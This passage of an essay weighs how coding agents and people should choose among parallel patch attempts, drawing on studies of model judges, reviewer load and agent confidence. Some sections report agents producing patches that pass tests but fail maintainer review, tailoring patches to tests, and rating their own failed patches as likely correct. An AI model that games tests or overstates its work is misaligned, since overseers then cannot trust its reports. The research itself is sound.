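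This happened at fewer than 4% of the steps. It raised MiniMax-M2.7's score on SWE-bench Verified from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost of an ordinary run, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times. Judging three complete attempts gave MiniMax a smaller gain at 3.50 times the cost, and DeepSeek the same gain at 4.19 times. Comparing alternatives at every step, with the agent's own model as the judge, cost more than three times as much as an ordinary run and gained almost nothing.

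These gains are smaller than the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs on the same benchmark. The costs also leave out the small model, which Zou and colleagues ran on their own machines and counted as free.

A preliminary test compared alternatives only at "closeout" steps, when the agent was finishing its work. MiniMax solved 76.6% of the issues at 1.29 times the cost. Lyu and colleagues' single agents also went wrong at this point, when they stopped after one successful check. Users of Claude Code or Codex can't easily intervene at every step, but they can tell the main agent to have a sub-agent look for faults before declaring the task done.

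### When several attempts pay

Suppose a correct patch is worth V dollars more to the developer than a wrong one or none. Let p be the success rate of a single attempt and S the success rate of the attempt chosen from N. Leaving aside the developer's own time, several attempts pay if:

> (S − p) × V > (N − 1) × C + J

Four attempts at $2 each and a $2 comparison cost $8 more than a single attempt. If p = 40% and S = 61%, they raise the chance of a correct patch by 21 percentage points, so they are worth the extra cost if a correct patch is worth more than $38, a low threshold for most commercial software. But if the chooser is so poor that S is below p, they are not worth it at any value of V. The quality of the choice therefore matters more than the price of the tokens for short tasks, though the price also matters for long ones. When Lyu and colleagues had teams of sub-agents work for hours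 on one program, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average.

S − p is largest when an agent succeeds on some attempts but not others and a reliable check can tell which ones succeeded. Even then, it makes sense to try a stronger model or a better instruction first, since either may achieve the same gain for less money. If they aren't enough, making the attempts one at a time is cheaper, but making them in parallel is better when a deadline matters more than a few dollars.

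The orders page is a poor case for three complete attempts. Adding an index is routine work that an agent will probably get right the first time, and the existing tests can't distinguish the three fixes. The developer mainly needs to know how up to date the list has to be, and can ask the warehouse staff before starting any agents.

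## Do people choose better than the model?

The warehouse staff know how old the orders list can be, but none of the three patches contains that information. Choosing among attempts therefore involves two questions: which attempts are correct, and which correct attempt the project wants. A chooser can often settle correctness by reading and running the code. What the project wants may depend on facts that nobody has written down:

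| Fact about the shop | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| Packers use the page to decide which parcel to send next | Rules out the cache |
| The team will spread the orders over several databases next year | Favours the summary table, because one index can't cover several databases |
| Another team has to approve every change to the database | Favours the cache, which needs no such change |
| New developers will soon maintain the code that changes orders | Counts against the summary table, which they would have to remember to update |

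The developer may know all of this, or at least know whom to ask. An orchestrator has this information only if someone has provided it or written it down in the project. So people usually know more about what the project needs, but that doesn't make them better at recognising correct code.

No published study appears to have had people and models choose among the same parallel attempts at a coding task. Existing experiments can therefore show what mistakes people and models make, but not which would choose better. A study comparing them would have to score each choice twice, once with hidden tests and once by asking the project's maintainers which attempt they wanted.

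### Developers with five patches to choose from

The experiment most like a best-of-N choice predates coding agents. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) asked 12 programmers, all doctoral students at MIT, to fix two bugs in C programs they didn't know. Half got only the location of the faulty line. The others also got five patches for each bug from a repair program. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The researchers warned that a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong, but didn't reveal that one of the five was correct.

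Programmers given patches produced about as many correct fixes as those without them, and took about as long to submit a first one. The six programmers with patches made 12 submissions. Seven were supplied patches submitted unchanged, one was a modified version of a supplied patch, and four were the programmers' own work. Cambronero and colleagues report that few of these programmers chose the correct patch.

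Screen recordings suggest why. The programmers spent only 21% of their time on the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the bug. They compared patches by opening them side by side or switching between files, although many patches differed in only one condition. They also neglected patches that made large changes, spending only about 3% of their time on two that each disabled a whole branch of the code, although one was the correct fix for its bug. A developer might dismiss the summary table for the orders page just as quickly, because it changes the most code.

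The experiment involved only six people and two bugs, too few to give a reliable success rate. The programmers also couldn't use debugging tools, and someone who knew the code would probably have done better. But it shows that people, like a model judge, can have difficulty choosing among several plausible patches that all pass the tests.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

Maintainers who know the code often reject patches that pass the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It had four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written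 each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all years earlier. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

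The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, errors that the tests had missed. They rejected others that worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches had only problems of style and quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

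This is a reason for anyone choosing among several attempts to look beyond the tests. Suppose a maintainer would accept half of the patches that pass, and that each rejection is independent of the others. Three passing attempts would then include at least one acceptable patch 88% of the time, but nobody could identify it from the test results. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts by the same model tend to break the same conventions.

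The maintainers judged one patch at a time, so we don't know how well they would have picked the best of several. They also worked without the project's automated checks, and the agents couldn't respond to criticism. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may already have fewer of them. A developer can also write the project's conventions into the instruction files that most sub-agents read, which would let a model check for some of what the maintainers want.

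### Predicting which code a developer will prefer

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges pick the same code as the developer who asked for it. The study used about 500 real choices from each of three settings: completions of unfinished code in an editor, edits that the developer had requested, and chat answers containing code. Each time, the developer had chosen between two outputs from different models. Thirteen model judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then compared the same two outputs.

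Human annotators did the same for 30 pairs from each setting. The table shows how often each agreed with the developer. For the judges, it counts only the pairs where swapping the two outputs didn't change the judge's choice:

| Type of output | Best judge | Majority of human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68% | 83% |
| Requested edit | 56% | 67% |
| Chat answer | 67% | 70% |

Even the best judge was only 6 to 18 points better than the 50% expected from guessing. Mittal and colleagues report a larger human lead because they also count a judge as wrong whenever the swap changed its choice. Leaving out those pairs probably overstates the judges' accuracy, since the swap is more likely to change a judge's choice when the pair is difficult. But with only 30 pairs per setting, each human figure could easily be off by eight points. The human lead on completions is fairly convincing,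 but the lead on chat answers is too small to be meaningful.

The human annotators also disagreed with the developer on a sixth to a third of the pairs. An outside programmer can't fully work out what another developer wants either. Similarly, METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the fixes that their projects had once merged. People in general may have only a small advantage over a model here, but the person who asked for the change has a much larger one.

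The judges' mistakes followed patterns. For completions, they gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. In one case, the developer chose a version that handled the first item in a list explicitly, while five of the eight judges with a stable preference chose the shorter version without that step. For chat answers, the judges preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and answers that suited their particular problem. A developer could correct some of these mistakes by telling the judge what to look for.

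These were short pieces of code, though. The two completions typically differed by five lines, while two agents' attempts can differ in their whole design. A developer's preference also doesn't prove that the code is correct, and the judges were older models.

When people assess correctness with a clear standard, models agree with them more. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave a model a checklist for each bug, which people had edited so that it would accept any valid fix and not only the original one. Human raters first assessed the patches separately and then discussed 34 on which they disagreed. Their separate ratings matched the agreed verdicts with a kappa of 0.76. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

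The model disagreed with the people's agreed verdicts on 25 patches, and in 22 of those cases it accepted a patch they had rejected. The people had also argued about 14 of those 22. The most common cause of disagreement was a change that went beyond the bug, which one reviewer may tolerate and another may not. The model was therefore more useful for discarding bad patches than for confirming good ones.

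When most patches are bad, a judge can often agree with human reviewers without being able to pick out the good ones. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers reviewed 244 agent patches and found 57 acceptable. A judge that rejected every patch would have agreed with them 77% of the time.

### Bugs that human reviewers miss

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon tested how well models find bugs that people missed. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that a person had later confirmed. In half of the changes, a human reviewer caught the bug before the project merged the change, and in the rest it came to light only afterwards. Agents then reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug.

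In its first five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found later. Any human review of the changes had missed the later bugs. The first group can't be used to measure how well people review, because it contains only bugs they found. But together the two results suggest that people and models miss different bugs, so it is worth having each check code the other has reviewed.

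The figures don't include false alarms. The agent's other four comments may have been wrong, and someone choosing among attempts could reject a correct one because of a fault that doesn't exist. The agents also scored up to 25.5% lower on private code from one large company. Yang and colleagues partly attribute this to bugs that a reviewer can't see from the change alone because they depend on the rest of the project. Some agents trusted a misleading description of the change or a misleading comment in the code. The agents also seldom ran code, and even Claude Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten of its steps.

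### When a model advises the person who chooses

In Cursor, a model compares the attempts, and then the user makes the final choice. The model's advice changes what the user looks at, so this may not be safer than leaving the choice to either one alone.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of them. They asked each developer to do three reviews: one without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT (then based on GPT-4), and one starting from a review that pointed out every planted fault. The developers believed a machine had written this last review too.

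Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. When they started from either kind of review, they mostly looked at the places it mentioned and seldom searched elsewhere. The places they commented on varied much more when they worked without help. ChatGPT's review helped them report more minor issues but no more serious ones. Even the complete review saved no time, because the developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They were also no more confident in the result.

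GPT-4 is old, and a better reviewer would point out more of the serious faults. But people would still tend to look only at what it pointed out, and they may check less as its advice improves. For example, if the orchestrator's comparison of the three orders pages listed load times and patch sizes but not the stale list, a developer who started from that comparison might never think about the stale list.

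Research outside programming suggests when a person improves on a model's choice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table compares the combination with whichever did better alone. An effect of 1 would mean an improvement of one standard deviation:

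| Experiments | Effect of combining |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 |
| Creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One set of tasks illustrates the last two rows. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 73% of the time, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for the two together. The AI also classified pictures of birds correctly 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to ignore the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, so the comment that Cursor's judge adds to its recommendation may do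 little to help users notice when the judge is wrong.

Choosing among coding attempts means choosing among given options, and on tasks of that kind, combining people with AI hurt performance on average. But the effect could differ between the two questions. A developer who overrules a good judge on a subtle point of correctness may be like the people who overruled the AI on hotel reviews. A developer who overrules it because packers use the page knows something the judge doesn't, which is closer to the bird example. This is only an analogy, because the experiments in the meta-analysis measured outcomes such as accuracy, and what a project wants is harder to score.

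Tufano and colleagues compared people with and without a model's review, but did not report how the model alone would have done on the same measures, so their study can't provide the missing comparison for code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed reviewers of AI-written code, lists controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion without enough checking) as future work.

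### More code for the same reviewers

A person who chooses well among three patches may not continue to do so all week. The best record of what happens as the volume of changes grows is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of changes each engineer merged with AI.

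The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

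A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Most of the additional reviews therefore showed no sign of a close reading, although a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, and neither did the rate of quick follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it may mean the lost human reviews had not been catching much. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and any code that is merely hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools.

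Open-source AI projects show similar changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined tens of thousands of their merged pull requests per quarter. As the share with traceable AI use rose to 17%, human review became less common and reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code without any trace of AI. AI-written pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive a human review, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for how much each contributor submitted. The difference may therefore come more from a few very productive contributors than from how reviewers treat AI code.

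Neither study shows that tired reviewers make worse choices, since reviewers can also skip a review that seems unnecessary. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, reports that the growing load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Reviewers also reported paying more attention to design and intent. This makes sense when time is limited if a person knows more than the model about what the project needs, but it leaves tests and models to catch more of the errors in the code.

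Best-of-N gives people more to read. If somebody at He and colleagues' company had to read three attempts for every change, the number of patches per reviewer would be about six times the original figure instead of twice. The developer who started the agents would probably do most of that reading and send only the winner for review. Still, reading and comparing three attempts takes more than three times the effort of reading one. A user on Cursor's forum complained that parallel agents sometimes produced "wildly different file names and structures", which made the results hard for a human reviewer to compare.

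A better interface may help with only part of this. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 developers supervised several agents working on different tasks, with and without a tool for keeping track of them. The tool helped the developers follow the agents' work, but they didn't necessarily feel more confident about checking the results.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes the same limit in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025). He reports that he can review and merge only one significant change at a time, however many agents he runs, and that he uses the others mainly for research and small maintenance jobs. He also finds code much easier to review if he chose the approach and wrote the specification himself, because he doesn't have to work out what it is for or whether it fits the project's plans.

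For the orders page, a developer who wrote the three directives knows what each patch should do and has to check whether it does. If the orchestrator came up with the approaches, the developer must also decide whether the shop wants a summary table.

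## When should a person make the choice?

Reading three patches carefully is worth a developer's time only if it leads to a better choice. The developer can instead review only the patch that the model chose. The model can also recommend an attempt and leave the decision to the developer, or the developer can choose the approach before any agent writes code.

### Let the model choose, and review the result

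The best argument for leaving the choice to the model is that reviewers are short of time. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents*, a lesson for engineering teams, recommends starting with two or three parallel sessions and adding more only while reviewers can keep up. If the orchestrator picks the winner, the reviewer reads one patch from a run with three attempts, just as they would from a run with one agent.

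*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents can replace human inspection. Its most direct evidence is progress on SWE-bench, where GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of tasks in early tests and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025. But those scores count patches that pass tests, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of such patches. The scores also measure how well agents write code rather than how well they choose among finished attempts.

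A person who reviews the result can catch a bad choice if they know what to look for. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, studied planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, such as that one vehicle has to be back by 10:00. On 22 of these tasks, 33% of the first plans by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were impossible to carry out. When the person could reject a plan and the agent could revise it up to twice, 8% of the final plans were impossible.

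The people in that study had written notes containing the missing facts. A developer who reviews the cached orders page has no such notes, and the page looks right until somebody changes an order. Someone who sees only the winning patch also doesn't learn that an index would have cut the load time to half a second without showing old data. The mistake can then become harder to fix. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that later code builds on an agent's unstated assumptions.

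Letting the model choose suits changes that are well tested and easy to reverse, such as making a calculation with known outputs run faster.

### Let the model recommend, and decide yourself

Cursor's `/best-of-n` command leaves the choice to the user by default. In a guide to how its own teams use Codex, OpenAI advises developers to pick the best of several attempts, and says they can combine parts of them for more complicated tasks. The guide draws on interviews and internal usage data, but doesn't test whether people choose better than the model would.

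This arrangement combines the model's ability to run and compare every attempt with the developer's knowledge of the shop. The developer can also reject all three attempts. Osmani (2026) argues in *The future of agentic coding* that the person in charge of the agents, or that person's employer, remains responsible for security flaws and licence violations in the code the agents write.

Having a developer choose works badly if they accept the model's recommendation without questioning it, because the team then pays for the developer's time without getting an independent judgment. It can also do harm if the developer overrules the model on a subtle point of correctness where the model's judgment is better. By the time anyone decides, the team has already paid for three complete patches.

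### Choose the approach before any agent writes code

For large changes, OpenAI advises developers to ask Codex for an implementation plan first and then use that plan in the prompt for the code. Osmani describes a similar step in Jules, Google's coding agent, which presents a plan and waits for the user's approval before carrying it out. He expects developers who manage several agents to spend most of their effort writing the specification at the start and reviewing the work at the end.

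Some Cursor users want to compare plans as well as patches. In the forum thread *Cursor 3*, one user wrote that plans are often the most valuable result of several attempts, and complained that `/best-of-n` doesn't work with Cursor's plan mode. The user in *Multi Agent Planning (LLM Council)* who got four similar plans wanted an agent to find the differences, ask the person about them and then write a single plan.

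A plan is short, and rejecting one wastes very little work. For the orders page, a developer only has to read "keep the list in memory for 60 seconds" to think of the packers, and can rule out the cache before an agent writes any of it.

But some differences appear only when the code runs. Nobody can be sure from a plan whether the index will reduce the load time to half a second or to two seconds. A plan for the summary table won't show which updates the finished patch will miss. In such cases, a developer who chooses early may reject the approach that would have worked best.

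Choosing early also requires the relevant facts to come up in time, and agents aren't good at asking for them. Tang and colleagues used an optimisation program to calculate which missing facts would change the best plan, and paired these with similar facts that wouldn't. For example, one vehicle's return time might change the plan while another's made no difference. Across 43 tasks, four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

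People also leave things out. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, the human participants failed to mention the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies. These were planning tasks, but a developer approving a plan for a cache could just as easily forget to mention the packers. The developer is more likely to mention them when asked how current the list must be than when asked for general approval.

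A person can choose the approach before the sub-agents start if the choice depends on what the project needs. If it depends on how well each approach works, it makes sense to have the sub-agents build their attempts and then compare the results.

### A rule for when to ask

The following rule is an illustration and doesn't come from a study. Let m be the probability that the model picks an acceptable attempt, and h the probability that the person does. L is the loss from a bad pick and C the cost of asking, both in hours of work. The expected loss is (1 − m) × L if the model chooses, and (1 − h) × L + C if the person does. Asking the person is better when:

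> (h − m) × L > C

Suppose the model picks an acceptable attempt 80% of the time, and a developer who reads all three patches does so 90% of the time. If a bad pick takes 10 hours to fix, asking the developer saves 0.1 × 10 = 1 hour on average. Reading the patches takes 1.5 hours, so it isn't worth it. Spending 15 minutes on a good comparison of the patches might raise the success rate only to 85%, but that would save half an hour on average, which is more than the comparison takes to read.

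A bad pick that costs 200 hours, perhaps because it corrupts customer records, changes the result. The table gives the average net saving compared with letting the model choose:

| What the person does | Bad pick costs 10 hours | Bad pick costs 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 15 minutes on a comparison (h = 0.85) | 0.25 hours | 9.75 hours |
| Spends 1.5 hours reading the patches (h = 0.90) | −0.5 hours | 18.5 hours |

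With these numbers, the model should choose if a bad pick wastes less than 5 hours. Between 5 and 25 hours, the short comparison is best, and above 25 hours the developer should read the patches.

Nobody knows h and m exactly, and they depend on how the orchestrator presents the choice. If the developer accepts every recommendation, h equals m and asking the developer gains nothing. C includes the interruption as well as the reading time, and it rises when the developer already has many reviews waiting.

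High stakes alone don't justify asking a person to choose, because if h is lower than m, asking makes the expected result worse, and the harm grows with L. A developer who can't tell the patches apart should find someone who can, or write a better test.

#### The value of a single question

The rule is a simple case of what decision theory calls the value of information. Information is worth having only if it could change a decision, and its value is the expected improvement in the result. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this idea into an agent that can either ask the user a question or act. Before asking, the agent estimates the probabilities of the possible answers and how well it could act after each one:

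> value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, and acts if no question is worth its cost.

For the orders page, suppose the orchestrator thinks there is an 80% chance that a list up to 60 seconds old is acceptable. If it isn't, choosing the cache costs the shop 20 hours of sorting out wrong shipments. If it is, choosing the index instead costs the staff one hour in total, because the page loads a little more slowly. (Assume the summary table is no better than the index.)

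| Choice without asking | If old data is acceptable (80%) | If it isn't (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | 0 hours | 20 hours | 4 hours |
| Index | 1 hour | 0 hours | 0.8 hours |

If the orchestrator doesn't ask, it should choose the index, which has an expected loss of 0.8 hours (48 minutes). A reliable answer would let it always make the better choice, saving those 48 minutes on average. Asking takes only a few minutes, so the orchestrator should ask. But if nobody cares about the difference between 0.05 and 0.5 seconds, the index is at least as good whatever the answer, so asking has no benefit. The orchestrator can then choose the index and tell the developer why.

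An orchestrator that acted whenever it was at least 75% sure would do worse here, because that rule doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. It would be sure enough that old data is acceptable to choose the cache, with an expected loss of 4 hours.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with thresholds they had tuned for each task. The method matched or beat these thresholds in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The researchers did not test it on coding, and its performance is limited by how accurately the model estimates what the user wants.

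#### Learning when to hand over a decision

Research on learning to defer studies systems that learn from past cases when to decide and when to pass a case to a person. The system has to consider how well both it and the person would do, because a difficult case isn't worth handing over if the person finds it equally difficult.

A team could start by recording what the model recommended, what the developer chose and how the patch turned out, but it would need many records. If the model did well in 40 of 50 choices, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, which is too wide a range to detect a ten-point difference between the model and the developer. The team also never learns how the rejected patches would have turned out. Most teams can therefore use the rule to think about a choice, but they will have to guess the numbers.

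### Can the model's confidence decide when to ask?

A team that can't estimate h and m might have the orchestrator ask a person whenever its confidence is low. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether that confidence is reliable. They had three models write patches for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder than SWE-bench Verified. Another agent running the same model then estimated the probability that each finished patch was correct. This agent could read the code but not run it.

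| Model | Patches that were correct | Average predicted probability | Ranking score | Ranking score when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ranking score is the probability that a correct patch gets a higher confidence than a failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. All three models were far too confident, and their confidence barely distinguished correct patches from failed ones.

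If patches that a model rates at 73% turn out to be right 35% of the time, a team can correct the average error by treating 73% as 35%. But this doesn't change which patches get the higher ratings, so it doesn't help the orchestrator decide when to ask a person.

If an orchestrator had asked a person only when its confidence was below 70%, it would have accepted 72% of the failed patches in the ordinary reviews without asking. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced this to 45% but roughly doubled the cost of a review. Agreement between models was no safer as a reason not to ask. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before any work had begun, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

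Newer models may judge their own work better. The study also compared patches for different tasks, and an orchestrator may find it easier to compare attempts at the same task. But even perfectly calibrated confidence that a patch is correct wouldn't be enough to choose one for the orders page. The model could be correctly confident that the cached page works as designed but lack the information to tell whether the warehouse can use it.

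### Signs that the choice needs a person

Some signs are easier to observe than the probabilities in the rule:

| Sign | Why it matters | On the orders page |
|---|---|---|
| The attempts differ in a way that users will notice | The project may want only one of the behaviours | The cache can show a shipped order as unshipped |
| The change is hard to undo | A bad pick costs more | All three fixes are fairly easy to remove, but a parcel sent twice is gone |
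| Security or important data is at stake | A bad pick can cost far more than the time to fix the code | A wrong status can lead to a wrong shipment |
| The tests are weak | The model has less evidence of which attempts work | No test changes an order and reloads the page |
| The judge's verdict changes with the order of the attempts | The model has no reliable preference | In the earlier example, this happened with the index and the cache |

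These signs call for different kinds of help. A person may be no better than a model at finding a security flaw in a patch, but can decide whether the project should accept a known risk. When the tests are weak, a developer can often help most by describing the expected behaviour, which the orchestrator can turn into a test. When the verdict changes with the order of the attempts, they may be equally good, and the orchestrator can pick either unless another sign is present.

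#### When a difference is worth asking about

A difference in behaviour between the attempts is the most useful of these signs, but it can also be caused by a bug. If the summary-table patch misses an update and shows a wrong status, the orchestrator should have the sub-agent fix the patch, not ask the developer whether the error is acceptable. The old data on the cached page, however, is a result of the approach itself, and any version that keeps the list for 60 seconds would have the same drawback.

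CONTRA, the system built by Fang and colleagues, distinguishes the two cases by running code. It first has a model list possible questions about a programming task, with two plausible answers to each, and drops the questions that are irrelevant or that the task description already answers. For each remaining question, it then does the following:

1. The model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
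2. CONTRA runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
3. It keeps the question only if there is an input on which at least two programs in each group agree and the groups give different results.

Two programs are less likely than one to show the same difference by accident. Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with simpler methods on 499 short programming tasks, 80 of which needed no clarification. The table gives averages over four models, with the benchmark's own list deciding which questions were needed:

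| Method | Share of questions asked that were needed | Share of needed questions that the method asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides when to ask | 42% | 19% |
| Ask when programs for the same task disagree | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

Models that decided for themselves whether to ask missed about four in five of the needed questions. Asking whenever programs disagreed found more of them, but five out of six of the questions asked were unnecessary. CONTRA did better on both measures, though it still missed most of the needed questions.

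An orchestrator with three finished attempts has only one attempt per approach, so it has the same difficulty as the method that relies on disagreement. To see whether a difference comes from the approach, it can inspect the code or have another sub-agent build a small second version. Fang and colleagues also released CONTRA as a Claude Code plugin, so a developer can look for such questions before starting the attempts.

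### How to put the choice to a person

Once the orchestrator has decided to ask a person, it should ask how the software should behave instead of handing over three patches. A question about behaviour takes less time to answer, and people who don't read code can answer it too, including a packer, who may be the best person to ask about the orders page.

#### Ask about a situation

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that writes such questions. It starts with many small programs that all fit the user's examples. It looks for a situation in which they behave differently, groups them by what they do, and describes each group as one of at most four answers. For example, the user might choose whether the program should return one row per user, one per user and date, or all rows when a table has several rows for one user. Socrates aims for groups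 of similar size so that any answer eliminates many programs.

Barnaby and colleagues compared these multiple-choice questions with an older method, in which the user sees an input and supplies the correct output. Eighteen computer-science students used both. They answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64.1% with the older method. A multiple-choice answer took 48 seconds on average, about 8 seconds less than an answer with the older method, though that difference could be due to chance.

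The students had read a description of what the program should do, so the study shows that they could express an intention they already knew. It didn't test whether they could work out what a business needs. The programs were small enough for Socrates to analyse their behaviour mathematically, but an orchestrator would have to read and run the attempts to find a situation that decides between them.

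For the orders page, it could send this message:

> When someone marks an order as shipped, how soon must the orders page show it?
>
> A. Immediately.
> B. Within 60 seconds.
> C. I need to check with someone.
>
> I tested this on all three versions by loading the page, marking an order as shipped and reloading. The index and summary-table versions showed the change immediately. The cached version showed the old status until its 60 seconds were up.
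>
> Usual load times are 0.5 seconds with the index, 0.2 with the summary table and 0.05 with the cache. The patches and full test output are linked below.

Answer A rules out the cache, so the orchestrator can recommend the index because it is the smaller change. Answer B allows all three, so the orchestrator can consider speed and maintenance. If the developer picks C, the orchestrator can leave the main checkout unchanged or suggest the index for now, which is acceptable either way.

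The message offers three answers, and it would offer no more even if there were ten attempts. If several attempts add an index, they should appear as one option, with their differences a click away. In the talk written up by AI Engineer, David Gomes of Cursor says the orchestrator's comparison can show which models took essentially the same approach and which contributed something different. For visual changes, he suggests previewing the versions before choosing.

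#### Give evidence the person can check

The orchestrator should report what it ran and what happened, because "all tests pass" wouldn't help anyone choose if it were true of all three versions. Anthropic's example of a sub-agent for this job starts the application, tries the changed behaviour and the two most closely related functions, and reports what it did, what it saw and anything that doesn't match the plan. It has instructions not to fix anything. The orchestrator could start one such sub-agent for each attempt and give them all the same steps.

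Anthropic's guide to sub-agents also recommends having a fresh sub-agent review finished work and check whether a patch is tailored too closely to the tests. Neither guide covers who should choose among several attempts, but both methods would give the person choosing better evidence.

#### Show the recommendation last

The message above leaves out the orchestrator's recommendation because seeing it first may influence how people judge everything else. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with 278 people and four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after reading an AI summary of its customer reviews and after reading the reviews themselves. The order of the summary and the reviews varied.

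The AI summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence whether they came first or second, and only they could replace a first impression. Participants also said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. If the same is true of code, a developer should see the test results before the orchestrator's verdict, and can't be expected to notice how much the verdict influences their choice.

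AI advice influences experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists revised their estimates after seeing the AI's advice, giving it almost as much weight as their own first judgement. The effect was stronger under time pressure, which is a reason to be careful about relying on a developer with a long queue of reviews to make the choice.

When a recommendation appears late, people may ignore good advice as well as bad. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested delayed recommendations in simulated medical emergencies. In 58 cases, participants had already answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they switched to a wrong answer in only two. When the recommendation was right, participants corrected their answers in 15 cases but kept their earlier wrong answers in 51 others.

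None of these studies involved code, but they suggest treating facts and advice differently. The orchestrator should show a failed test or a security flaw at once, because the developer needs that information to choose well. If the choice depends on what the shop needs, the orchestrator should withhold its recommendation until the developer has answered. If the choice depends on a difficult point of correctness, where the model may be more reliable than the developer, it should show the recommendation after the evidence but before the final decision.

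#### Keep the answer

The developer should have to answer each question only once. OpenAI advises teams to keep an `AGENTS.md` file, which Codex reads with every task, for business rules and other facts that Codex can't infer from the code. For the orders page, one line would be enough: "Packers use this page to choose the next parcel, so order status must always be current." The next agent that works on the page will then have the fact that all three sub-agents lacked.
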